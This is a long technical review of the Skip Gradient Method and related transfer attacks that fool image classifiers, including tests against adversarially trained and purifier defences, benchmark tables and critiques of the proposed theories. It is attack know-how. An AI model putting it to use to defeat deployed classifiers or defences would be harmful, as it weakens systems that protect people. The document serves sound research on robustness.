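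The 57.36% average for residual modules alone raises doubt about the value of separate factors. In Fang and colleagues' tests, SGM with its single factor averaged 65.2% from the same surrogate on five of the same targets. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues' average also includes models outside those five, among them a vision transformer that is much harder to fool. Still, these figures give no evidence that 2,000 trials found module weights much better than SGM's single factor. The ablation doesn't test SGM with a single tuned factor on the same targets, which would have settled the question.

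Searching over the convolution weights alone scores nearly 19 points higher than searching over the residual module weights alone. Adding both the module weights and the linearised ReLU to the convolution search gains another 14, but Xu and colleagues don't report a version with only one of them added. The most useful single ingredient in PAS is therefore the convolution search, which relies on an artificial skip path. Its success fits the idea that much of a surrogate's exact gradient is specific to that surrogate, and that replacing some of it with something cruder can help. It is weaker evidence on whether the gradient along the network's real skip connections is special.

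### The use of a second model

PAS has an advantage over a plain transfer attack because it uses a second model, VGG19, to score 2,000 sets of weights. An attacker with VGG19 could also attack it together with the surrogate, so Xu and colleagues compared PAS with two ensemble attacks on ResNet-152 and VGG19. Against Inception-v3, simple averaging succeeded on 27.56% of images, and a method that reduces the variance between the models' gradients succeeded on 43.46%. PAS succeeded on 83.82%, so access to VGG19 alone can't explain its result.

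VGG19 also appears to be one of the eight targets in the ablation's average of 90.43%, but this inflates the average only slightly. Even if PAS fooled VGG19 on every image, the average over the other seven would be 89.1%.

Repeating the search with different validation models gives a stronger answer. The average was 94.04% with DenseNet-121, 93.10% with ResNet-18 and 91.05% with Inception-v3. When Xu and colleagues scored the weights on the surrogate itself, so that the attacker needed no other model, the average was still 87.81%, only 2.6 points lower than with VGG19.

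The search compares weights by the success of one-step attacks on the surrogate. Almost every iterated attack succeeds there, which leaves little room to tell weights apart, but one-step success can still improve. SGM also raises one-step success on both the surrogate and other models. A direction that stays useful over a single large step on the surrogate seems to work on other models too, at least often enough to guide a search for weights that make attacks transfer.

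This largely removes the objection about the extra model, but PAS still takes more effort, since it tunes dozens of weights over 2,000 trials while SGM has one number to tune. An attacker with a fixed surrogate and many images can easily run that many trials, but the difference makes the comparison uneven if the aim is to learn which paths matter.

### Where the search puts low weight

Xu and colleagues plotted the selected weights against depth. The last modules often had much lower weights than the rest. In the middle of the network, high and low weights were mixed irregularly, but the search did not give low weights to several neighbouring layers at once. The researchers suggest that a long run of low weights would lose too much information.

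The low weights at the end agree with earlier results. Wu and colleagues improved transfer from a ResNet-18 by bypassing its last two modules in the backward pass, and Zhu and colleagues also weaken the later layers in IAA. A module's position therefore seems to matter as well as path length. If only length mattered, weakening a module near the output would help no more than weakening one near the image, because each lies on exactly half the paths.

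A low weight means different things in different parts of the graph, which complicates this evidence. On a residual module, it reduces the module's share of the gradient and shifts the attack towards the skip connection. On a split convolution, it replaces the exact gradient with the channel-sum gradient, which does not necessarily make the total gradient smaller. Xu and colleagues describe both as skipping the gradient. A low weight on a late convolution shows that its exact gradient was unhelpful in the search, but not that the attack uses less gradient from that part of the network.

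Xu and colleagues interpret the irregular pattern in the middle as a sign that some intermediate modules may carry features that many models share, while others do not. Chance could also produce it. Changing one weight out of dozens probably alters the score by much less than the search can detect with 256 images, so weights that hardly matter could end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Repeating the search on the same surrogate with new random seeds would distinguish the two explanations, since only weights that matter should come out similar each time. Xu and colleagues don't report doing this.

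## Tests on other architectures, defended models and common benchmarks

Nearly all the surrogates so far have been convolutional networks, most of them residual. In their study of generalised skip connections, Wang, Mo and colleagues also tried SGM on vision transformers and on a network without skip connections. They first posted the study in October 2024, and the revised version probably dates from 2026, since it cites a paper from that year.

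They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that all their surrogates classified correctly, using ε = 16, ten steps and γ = 0.6, and tried the results on ten undefended targets. These are the transfer success rates against VGG-16, in percent:

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.00 | 58.68 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 16.34 | 21.04 |
| Inception-v3 | 29.74 | 45.43 |

The ResNet-50 result may be unreliable. The same adversarial examples supposedly fooled a ResNet-152 on 99.98% of images, while the success rate on every other target in that row is at most 65%. Rates close to 100% normally occur only on the surrogate itself, so the examples may have been generated on a ResNet-152 by mistake. However, another row supports a gain of about this size. An attack labelled PI has almost the same success rate as PGD on VGG-16 (44.85%), and adding SGM raises it to 62.02%.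 On ResNet-152, PI with SGM reaches a more believable 70.34%.

### Attention and feed-forward modules

In a vision transformer, SGM decays the gradient at both the attention modules and the feed-forward modules, which are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). If $J_A$ and $J_M$ are the derivatives of an attention module and the MLP module that follows it, the gradient that leaves this block is

$$g\,(I+\gamma J_M)(I+\gamma J_A) = g + \gamma\, gJ_M + \gamma\, gJ_A + \gamma^2\, gJ_MJ_A.$$

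The rule is the same as for a ResNet, except that each block has two modules. ViT-B has 12 blocks, so it has 24 modules.

SGM helped less on ViT-B than on the convolutional surrogates. It raised PGD's average success rate over the ten targets from 12.0% to 15.6%. It added more to SIA, an attack that randomly transforms separate parts of the image, raising its success rate on VGG-16 from 47.42% to 56.67%. When Wang, Mo and colleagues combined SGM with TGR and VDC, two attacks designed for transformers, SGM added between 0.2 and 4.4 points.

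The largest apparent gain on ViT-B looks like a copying error. The success rates for SGM combined with MFAA, an attack on a network's intermediate features, are identical to those for a different pair of methods on all ten targets. The jump from 27% to 41% on VGG-16 in that row therefore can't be used as evidence.

Wang, Mo and colleagues also tested whether attention modules or MLP modules matter more. They removed the gradient through the modules nearest ViT-B's output and tested the adversarial examples on VGG19. Removing it through both an attention module and an MLP module raised the success rate by 2.32 points, the best result. Removing it through only the attention module helped more than removing it through only the MLP module.

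They then gave the attention and MLP modules separate decay factors and tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 for each. Moderate decay of the attention gradients improved transfer, but decaying only the MLP gradients did not. Decaying both worked best. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that attention captures more model-specific features.

Too much decay at the attention modules made transfer worse than with ordinary PGD. Wang, Mo and colleagues attribute this to a loss of useful information, and the vision transformer's design suggests a more specific reason. A standard ViT predicts from a class token, which starts with the same value for every image. The skip connections and MLP modules process each token separately, so only attention can carry gradient from the class token back to the image patches.

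Every path that reaches the image therefore passes through at least one attention module, so the all-skip path contributes nothing. As the decay factor for attention approaches zero, the attack relies increasingly on paths with exactly one attention module. The sharp fall in transfer suggests that these paths, the shortest usable ones, are not enough and are not the best for an attacker here.

### Parallel branches in Inception-v3

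Inception-v3 has no skip connections around its blocks. A typical block sends its input through four parallel branches and concatenates their outputs. One branch has a single convolution, another has two, a third has three, and the fourth has pooling followed by a convolution.

The gradients from the four branches add up at the block's input. Wang, Mo and colleagues multiply the gradient by γ at every convolution and leave it unchanged at the pooling operation. If $B_i$ is the derivative of branch $i$ and $g_i$ is the part of the incoming gradient that enters it, the result is

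$$\gamma\, g_1B_1 + \gamma\, g_2B_2 + \gamma^2 g_3B_3 + \gamma^3 g_4B_4.$$

The common factor of γ does not affect the attack. With γ = 0.6, the branches with one convolution have a relative weight of 1, the branch with two has 0.6, and the branch with three has 0.36.

The differences build up over the network's eleven Inception blocks, some of which have longer branches. After the stem, the shortest path passes through 9 convolutions and the longest through 42. SGM therefore reduces the longest path's weight by a factor of about 20 million relative to the shortest path's weight.

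SGM raised PGD's average success rate over the ten targets from 17.1% to 26.7%. This is a larger relative gain than on ViT-B, although ViT-B has 24 skip connections. The comparison slightly favours Inception-v3, because γ = 0.6 is close to the best value for Inception-v3 but milder than the best value for ViT-B.

The result suggests that path length matters more than identity links themselves. In the four-branch blocks, every branch contains a convolution, so the attacker cannot favour a path that leaves the input unchanged. Reducing the gradient according to the number of learned layers still improves transfer to targets with and without skip connections.

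The evidence is imperfect because the two of the eleven blocks that halve the resolution each have a branch with only max pooling. Pooling passes each gradient value back to the position of the largest input without multiplying it by learned weights, so these branches work somewhat like skip connections, and SGM does not decay their gradients. Longer branches also tend to cover a wider area of the image, so part of the gain could come from favouring local features over wider ones.

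A control test showed that a single decay on the longest branch is not enough. It slightly lowered success on eight targets and slightly raised it on two. On VGG-16, the success rate was 28.86% with the single decay, 29.74% with ordinary PGD and 45.43% with the decay applied at every convolution. The single decay is much weaker because it can reduce a path's relative weight by at most a factor of 275 over the whole network.

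This control still fits poorly with the path-length explanation, which predicts at least a small improvement from weakening the longest branch. In a separate experiment that dropped one branch at a time from the backward pass, removing the branch with three convolutions gave the highest success rate on VGG19, 35.34%. The two experiments used slightly different attacks, but that alone doesn't obviously explain why removing the longest branch helped and weakening it did not.

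### Other surrogates and the best decay factor

MLP-Mixer replaces the attention modules of a vision transformer with MLPs that mix information between patches, and keeps the skip connections. With this network as the surrogate, SGM raised the success rate of the diverse-inputs attack (DI) by 10.42 points on ConViT-B, a vision transformer, and by 7.30 points on VGG-16. SGM therefore also helps when the surrogate is a transformer-like network without attention.

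Wang, Mo and colleagues decayed the gradient at every ReLU in P-DARTS, a convolutional network whose layout came from an automated search. Adding SGM to MaskBlock, an attack that hides parts of the image in turn, raised its success rate on VGG19 from 22.64% to 31.94%. The search could include skip connections in the layout, so P-DARTS is a weaker test of the path-length idea than Inception-v3, although the researchers treat it as another network without skip connections.

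They also tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 on six surrogates. The best value was about 0.2 for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for Inception-v3, and ViT-B also did better with lower values. They suggest that skip connections provide more transferable gradient and so allow stronger decay, which would make the gradient vanish in a network without them.

Much of the difference may come from where the method applies γ. A decay of 0.2 per module in a ResNet-50 is about the same as 0.6 per convolution, and in Inception-v3 the decay already applies at each convolution. The two networks therefore seem to need almost the same decay per learned layer, which further supports the path-length explanation.

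The study's main text says that the best γ depends more on the surrogate than on the target. An appendix says the opposite but describes its results as the same as the main text's, so "surrogate" and "target" are probably swapped there. Wang, Mo and colleagues also report that SGM improves the transfer of attacks between language models.

### Defended targets

Wu and colleagues tested SGM in 2020 on three models defended by ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made on several other networks. They used 20 attack steps instead of ten. For an Inception-v3 trained in this way, the transfer success rates were:

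| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.47 | 18.16 |
| Momentum (MI) | 24.20 | 31.79 |
| Diverse inputs (DI) | 28.48 | 34.84 |
| SGM | 31.57 | 41.45 |
| Translation-invariant attack (TI) | 45.36 | 42.76 |
| TI with SGM | 52.62 | 46.11 |

SGM more than doubled PGD's success rate, but TI alone did better than SGM, as Dong and colleagues had designed it for attacking defended models. Combining the two worked best, so SGM adds something that TI's smoothing of the gradient over neighbouring pixels does not. When Wu and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together, TI had a success rate of 75.04% on this target, and TI with SGM had 87.65%.

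Against defended models, ResNet-152 was a better surrogate than DenseNet-201 only for the two attacks that use TI. For the other four attacks, DenseNet-201 was still better, as it was against undefended models. Wu and colleagues describe the reversal as if it applied to all six attacks.

The revised study tested other defences. Fast-AT and RA are adversarially trained networks. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies noisy copies of the image, and HGD and NRP use a separate network to remove the perturbation before classification. Wang, Mo and colleagues report these success rates for PGD:

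| Defence | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 21.25 | 22.40 | 1.15 |
| RA | 4.03 | 4.51 | 0.48 |
| RS | 63.15 | 64.27 | 1.12 |
| HGD | 11.78 | 29.53 | 17.75 |
| NRP | 57.38 | 61.61 | 4.23 |

The study reports identical results for PGD and another attack on a third adversarially trained model, CFA, so at least one set is probably wrong. Adding SGM to RFA, an attack that uses a slightly robust surrogate, raised the success rate on CFA from 9.40% to 13.13%.

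Wang, Mo and colleagues combined SGM with five attacks, and its gain against the HGD denoiser ranged from 4.7 to 17.8 percentage points. The gain was largest for plain PGD, but this figure may also be unreliable if those adversarial examples are the same ones that fooled ResNet-152 99.98% of the time. However, the gain for RFA was almost as large, from 23.48% to 40.42%.

SGM's gains against adversarially trained models are much smaller in the revised study than in 2020. One reason may be that the defences differ, since ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples from other networks, while Fast-AT and CFA train each network on examples made to fool that network itself. The Fast-AT and CFA models were trained with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, but SGM barely improved attacks on them even when the attack's budget was 16/255.

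The success rates on defended models may also include mistakes that the models would have made without an attack. Wang, Mo and colleagues chose images that the surrogates classified correctly, but the defended models may have misclassified some of them, because adversarial training and smoothing usually make a model less accurate on ordinary images. Part of the 63.15% for RS, for example, could come from such mistakes. They count equally with and without SGM, so they affect the gain much less than the absolute rates.

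### The February 2026 benchmark

Studies of SGM have used different images, targets and settings, so their success rates are hard to compare. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework. For most of the untargeted attacks, they used 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. They ran SGM and IAA with momentum, so the plain momentum attack (MI) is the right baseline.

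The table gives the percentage of images misclassified under MI, SGM, IAA, ghost networks and MUP. IAA is Zhu, Sun and Li's attack, which smooths the activations and weakens the residual modules. MUP, a method from 2023, masks the surrogate's least important parameters to reduce overfitting.

| Model or defence | MI | SGM | IAA | MUP | Ghost networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
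| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 73.2 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 45.9 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 18.9 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| PiT | 22.5 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 32.3 | 29.3 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 41.9 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.6 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| HGD | 17.9 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 26.3 |
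| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 28.4 | 28.6 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 43.9 |

The average over all 13 models includes the surrogate, on which every attack almost always succeeds. Over the seven other undefended models, MI averages 34.3% and SGM 47.2%. SGM adds about 13 points even to an attack that already uses momentum, and it raises the success rate on each of the seven. This is good independent evidence for the original result.

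Over the five defences, the average rises only from 31.5% to 34.9%. SGM adds 7.4 points against HGD and 5.8 against NRP, but less than 2 points against each of the others. As in the revised study, the gains are larger against the two trained purifiers than against adversarial training or smoothing. DiffPure also removes the perturbation, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator), but SGM barely helps against it.

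The results for adversarial training also suggest that defended models' errors on unmodified images inflate the reported success rates of attacks. Plain I-FGSM fools ViT on only 7.5% of images and Inception-v3 on 17.7%, yet its reported success rate on the adversarially trained model is 39.7%. Most of that 39.7% is probably the model's error rate without any attack.

MUP and SGM have nearly the same average, which conflicts with the revised SGM study, where Wang, Mo and colleagues chose MUP as their main comparison and found SGM clearly better. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and momentum, the average success rate on their ten targets was 47.3% without either method, 52.2% with MUP and 56.6% with SGM. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, MUP lowered PGD's success rate on VGG-16 from 29.74% to 21.62%.

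In the benchmark, by contrast, MUP beats SGM on VGG-16 and Inception-v3, while SGM does better on MobileNet-v2 and most of the transformers. Wang, Mo and colleagues used the settings from MUP's original paper but chose SGM's γ after a sweep that included their own surrogates and targets, which may have favoured SGM. Differences in surrogate weights or images could also help explain why the two studies disagree. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the evidence does not show that favouring short paths works better than masking unimportant parameters.

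Neither attack is strong by current standards. Of the 17 model-related attacks in the benchmark that are not specific to transformers, only one has a lower average than SGM. LLTA, which combines random decay factors with meta-learning, averages 68.7%. The best, DRA, reaches 86.4% after fine-tuning the surrogate so that its gradients better match the data distribution.

BPA is more comparable to SGM because it also leaves the forward pass unchanged. It replaces the derivatives of ReLU and max pooling with smoother ones, so more gradient gets through. BPA averages 66.5%, 20 points higher than SGM. With the settings in this benchmark, an attacker can therefore gain more from changing how the gradient passes through nonlinear operations than from reweighting the skip connections.

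SGM remains useful in combination with other attacks because it requires almost no extra computation. The benchmark doesn't test combinations of attacks from different categories, but the revised SGM study does. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, is among the strongest attacks in the benchmark, with an average success rate of 74.0%. In the revised study, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, adding SGM to BSR raised its success rate from 81.56% to 90.67% on SENet-154 and from 51.98% to 69.91% on Visformer-S.

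### Unfair comparisons

Wang, Ge and colleagues built the benchmark partly because they thought many papers compared new attacks with weak or unsuitable alternatives. They found that several later gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from points near the image. VMI-FGSM scored 52.7% on average, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM. Some papers also tested attacks that transform the image only against attacks that modify the gradient, which usually transfer less well.

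They recommend comparing attacks within the same category first, then testing how well different categories combine. On this view, IAA and MUP are fair alternatives to SGM, while MI and DI are mainly methods to combine with it. In 2020, Wu and colleagues compared SGM with MI and DI and also combined it with them, and the results for the combinations were more informative.

The choice of pretrained weights can also affect the results, because two papers that both use a "ResNet-50" can have quite different surrogates. The torchvision library now provides ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes the networks more robust. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend these newer weights.

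Some studies also test adversarial examples as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker would normally have to save them as image files. Saving rounds every pixel value to a whole number, and JPG also compresses the image. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing. They also want researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, since many recent attacks compute gradients on several copies of the image at every step. SGM would compare better if this were reported, because it needs only one gradient per step.

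### Whether the usual test overstates transfer

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They argued that with a perturbation budget as large as ε = 16, a high success rate may not mean that two models share an adversarial direction. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so a perturbation that damages the image enough could fool many unrelated models.

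They tested this on 500 images that all the models classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the targets were ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network), ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives average transfer success rates for plain PGD and for OPS, the attack with the highest average in the February benchmark.

| Test | PGD | OPS |
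|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 16 | 6.2 | 71.9 |
| Untargeted, ε = 4 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Targeted, ε = 16 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Targeted, ε = 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Reducing the budget ε to 4 cut OPS's average transfer success from 71.9% to 14.3%, although the attack still succeeded on 96.4% of images on the surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend untargeted attacks at ε = 4 as the main test and targeted attacks at ε = 16 as a further check.

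The drop shows that high transfer rates depend heavily on the budget, but it doesn't prove that the original successes came from general damage to the image. A smaller budget also weakens the effect of a perturbation along a direction the models share. In the linear explanation used by Goodfellow and colleagues, a quarter of the budget has a quarter of the effect on the target. The attack can still succeed on the surrogate because it follows the surrogate's own gradient, so it exceeds the change needed to fool that model by a much wider margin.

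At ε = 16, PGD fools these models on only 6.2% of images. This also counts against a simple version of the damage explanation, in which any perturbation within that limit is enough to confuse them. However, OPS may make larger changes within the limit, so random noise with the same average change per pixel would be a useful control for each attack.

Some evidence of this kind already exists for SGM. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SGM transferred better than MI while changing the image much less, so the amount of distortion can't explain its advantage over MI. SGM changed the image somewhat more than PGD did, but its advantage over PGD is probably too large for the extra distortion to explain.

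Wang, Zheng and colleagues also question what researchers can conclude from a single choice of surrogate, because that choice can matter more than the attack. Plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin-B averaged 78.5% at ε = 16, higher than OPS from the ordinary ResNet-50. They don't object to using one surrogate at a time, and they do so in their own tests.

Part of that average comes from a 95.6% success rate on an ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B alone, PGD from the robust Swin-B averaged 69.7%, compared with 74.2% for OPS from the ResNet-50. Even so, changing the surrogate raised the success rate of the simplest iterated attack almost to that of the benchmark's best attack. Jiang and Chen's results with adversarially trained surrogates are consistent with this.

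PGD examples also transferred poorly between two ResNet-50s, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially. At ε = 4, examples from the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 5.6%. This weakens the idea, suggested by both Wu and colleagues and Wang, Mo and colleagues, that attacks work best between similar architectures, since how the two models were trained can matter more.

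Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test SGM, but the revised SGM study by Wang, Mo and colleagues partly overlaps with their work. They varied ε from 4 to 16 with six surrogates and ten targets, keeping γ at 0.6, and found that SGM improved PGD throughout the range. They report the gains relative to PGD's success rate, which can make a small difference look large. For example, if PGD succeeds on 4% of images, a relative gain of 50% adds only two percentage points.

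Their targeted attacks provide stronger evidence, because random damage to an image rarely makes a model predict one particular wrong class. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 16 and 300 steps, SGM raised the Logit attack's average success rate over ten targets from 35.2% to 53.3%. It also helped CFM, which mixes in features from unmodified images, although the paper's text and table give different figures. For ConViT-B, the text gives an increase from 39.02% to 47.10%, while the table gives 23.46% to 32.18%.

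## Explanations of why short paths transfer

These gains do not explain why weakening the residual modules turns a surrogate's gradient towards directions that affect other models. Researchers have proposed shared low-level features, movement away from the data distribution, weaker interactions between pixels and reduced overfitting as explanations. Higher success rates are about equally consistent with all of these, so they provide little evidence about which are correct.

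### Shared low-level features

Wu and colleagues argue that skip connections preserve low-level features, the simple patterns such as edges and textures that early layers detect. If separately trained models share these features, a gradient that comes mainly through the skip connections should transfer well.

They inferred this from the algebra of the forward pass without measuring it. In the three-block expansion, the first block's input $z_0$ appears as a separate term in the output $z_3$. But later modules can add terms that cancel part of it, and in a real ResNet, learned projections also transform it. The expansion doesn't show how much low-level information reaches the last layer, or whether other models contain the same information.

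It is also unclear whether the gradient on a short path is low-level. Backpropagation starts from the class scores, and on the all-skip path the gradient passes from the last block to the early features as if the modules in between did nothing. This gradient is a crude estimate of how the early features affect the predicted class, and it depends on the classifier as much as on the edges and textures.

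Wang, Mo and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of network representations by Simon Kornblith and colleagues as evidence that intermediate features are very similar across models. They use it to motivate attacks that disturb a chosen intermediate layer, not to explain SGM. Intermediate features are not the lowest ones, and similar features do not guarantee similar gradients. For example, two models may both detect stripes, but only one may rely on them to recognise a tiger.

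An attacker could test the low-level explanation by decaying only the early modules or only the late ones. If the gain comes from access to early features, decaying the late modules should produce most of it. Some evidence supports this prediction. PAS tends to give late modules low weights, and attacks from a ResNet-18 improved when the gradient bypassed its last two modules. The result for Inception-v3 fits less well, because there SGM reweights parallel branches at the same depth and has almost no way to bypass a block.

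### Movement away from the data distribution

Models usually classify new images correctly if the images resemble the training data, but often fail on unusual ones. Zhu, Sun and Li use this to explain transfer in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*. They found that adding a little random noise to some images fools several models, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better with different surrogates. They hypothesize that such images lie in low-density regions of the data, where models have not learned well. The images could also just be hard ones close to every model's decision boundary.

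On this view, a good attack moves an image in the direction that makes it less typical of its class. Let $p_D(x|y)$ be the probability density of images in class $y$. The gradient of its logarithm points towards more typical images, so its negative points away from them. If $u(x) = \nabla_x\ell/\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2$ is the attack direction, scaled to length 1, the alignment measure used for IAA is

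$$\mathrm{AAI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle u(x),\, -\nabla_x \log p_D(x|y)\big\rangle = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\nabla\!\cdot u(x)\big].$$

Wang, Mo and colleagues print the first form without its minus sign, but their explanation and their second form both require it. Nobody knows the true density, so an attacker can't calculate the first form directly. Integration by parts turns it into the second form, the average divergence of the attack direction, which the attacker can calculate with only the surrogate and a sample of images. The measure is high when the attack directions at neighbouring images of a class spread apart.

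In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the underlying idea with DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate to follow the data distribution and was the best model-related attack in the February benchmark. They scored the resulting images with Energy, a method for detecting images outside the distribution. With ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, DRA moved the images further from the distribution than ordinary PGD did.

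This is reasonable support for the idea that leaving the distribution helps transfer. However, fine-tuning changes the surrogate in many ways, and Energy scores images from a classifier's outputs, which an attack is designed to change. A low score may therefore reflect a less confident classifier rather than a less typical image. Zhu, Chen and colleagues did not test the decay factor either.

Wang, Mo and colleagues try to connect SGM to this idea with a proposition about a very small model. It has a two-dimensional input, two outputs and one residual block:

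$$\hat y = x + g(x), \qquad \ell = \sum_i y_i \max(0,\, 1-\hat y_i).$$

The loss is a hinge loss, which stops changing once the correct class's score reaches 1. The proposition assumes that the derivatives of $g$ are small ($\lVert\nabla g\rVert_F \le 1$) and that its second derivatives satisfy

$$0 \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i^2} \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

everywhere in the data distribution. It concludes that at least one γ between 0 and 1 gives SGM an alignment as high as the ordinary gradient's, or higher.

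The proof compares the two ends of γ's range. As γ approaches 0, the attack direction becomes the same for every image of a class, so its divergence and alignment are both zero. Wang, Mo and colleagues argue that the ordinary gradient's alignment is negative or zero, so some decay must give an alignment at least as high.

This argument works when the ordinary gradient's alignment is negative, but it guarantees an improvement only for γ close to 0. Attacks with γ near 0 rely almost entirely on the skip connection and work badly in a real ResNet. With an alignment of zero, the attack also doesn't move images away from the distribution on average. The proposition therefore can't explain why γ = 0.2 works well in a network with 16 or 50 blocks.

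The stated conditions don't guarantee a negative alignment either. Suppose the module's contribution to the correct class's score has slopes of −0.5 and 0.5 in the two input coordinates, a second derivative of $s$ in each coordinate and a mixed second derivative of $2s$, where $s$ is positive. These values satisfy all the conditions. The divergence of the attack direction at this point is about $1.41s$ for the ordinary gradient and $0.13s$ at γ = 0.5, and it approaches zero as γ does, so the ordinary gradient has better alignment than any decayed one. The proposition is false for a class whose images all lie near such a point.

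It also explains little about modules built from ReLUs, because their second derivatives are zero except where a ReLU switches on or off. Away from those points, both alignments in this small model are zero, so the inequality holds, but SGM gives no improvement.

Wang, Mo and colleagues follow the proposition with transfer success rates rather than measurements of alignment. A more useful test would measure the alignment of SGM's direction on trained networks at several values of γ. If the explanation is right, alignment should peak at the same γ as transfer. The explanation needs a further argument to cover targeted attacks, because moving an image away from its own class does not determine which other class it approaches.

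### Weaker interactions between pixels

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* explains transfer by how changes to different pixels combine. Suppose changing one pixel raises the loss by 1, changing another raises it by 2, and changing both raises it by 5. The two changes have an interaction of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. If changing both raised the loss by 3, the interaction would be zero. In a full image, the interaction between two pixels is this difference averaged over different combinations of changes to the other pixels.

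For a small perturbation $\delta$, the interaction between pixels $a$ and $b$ is approximately $\delta_a H_{ab}\delta_b$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Summing over all pairs, including each pixel with itself, gives $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Interactions are therefore strong when the perturbation follows directions in which the loss curves sharply upwards.

Iterated attacks tend to do this. Suppose an attack takes many tiny steps with a total length of β. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, it multiplies the corresponding part of the original gradient by

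$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda}-1}{\lambda},$$

whereas a single step multiplies it by β. With β = 1 and λ = 2, these factors are 3.2 and 1, so the iterated attack has about ten times as much interaction along that direction. This fits the observation that iterated attacks often transfer worse than single-step ones.

The twelve-methods paper also tested the link between interactions and transfer on 50 ImageNet images, using two ResNets and two DenseNets. It divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid and measured interactions between the grid regions. It varied the attack settings but kept the length of the perturbation fixed. For every pair of surrogate and target, perturbations with stronger interactions transferred worse. This is a correlation within one kind of attack, however, and interaction strength and transfer could both depend on something else, such as how closely the attack follows the surrogate's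 individual gradient.

The proposed reason is that models differ in which wrong class they rank second. If a surrogate ranks "dog" second for an image of a cat, an attack on it tends to push the image towards "dog", which may not work on a model that ranks "fox" second. An attack that raises the scores of many wrong classes more evenly should transfer better, and under the paper's assumptions it also has weaker interactions.

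The proofs make strong assumptions. They use cross-entropy loss, ignore the sign operation, clipping and all derivatives beyond the second, and assume that the perturbation does not significantly change which ReLUs are on. With the ReLUs fixed, the class scores are linear in the image, so all the curvature comes from the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. The theory therefore leaves out interactions that arise inside the residual modules, although a theory of path length seems to need them.

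The paper has no separate theorem for SGM. It compares the decay factor to dropout on the gradient and relies on the same group's earlier result that dropout weakens interactions. The comparison is exact in one respect. If an attacker removes each module from the backward pass at random with probability $1-\gamma$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g\,(I+b_LJ_L)\cdots(I+b_1J_1)\big] = g\,(I+\gamma J_L)\cdots(I+\gamma J_1),$$

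where each $b_i$ is independently 1 with probability γ and 0 otherwise. This is SGM's gradient. But ordinary dropout also changes the forward pass, so a result about it doesn't automatically carry over to SGM.

Interactions grow with the square of the perturbation's size, and SGM usually makes the gradient smaller. If the sign operation is ignored, SGM could therefore weaken interactions just by shrinking the perturbation, without changing the direction of the attack. A fair comparison must use perturbations of equal size.

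According to the theory, the random factors in skip connection erosion act roughly like noise added to the network's output, which makes the average probabilities less extreme. If a class score moves up or down by 1 with equal chance, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.86 on average, and one of 0.05 becomes 0.07. In the theory, this spreads the attack over more of the wrong classes. The effect depends on averaging, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that attacks made on a single ghost network transfer worse than attacks made on the original. But the argument assumes that the gradients of the class scores are orthogonal and equally long, and it treats erosion as noise even though each ghost's changes depend on the image.

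The best evidence that this explanation applies to SGM comes from an attack that penalises interactions directly. The experiment used 1,000 images and ε = 16, and scored each attack on its best perturbation from 100 steps, so the success rates are higher than in the usual ten-step tests. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over six or seven undefended targets.

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with penalty | SGM | SGM with penalty |
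|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 41.9 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.1 | 61.0 | 71.9 | 77.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 85.4 |
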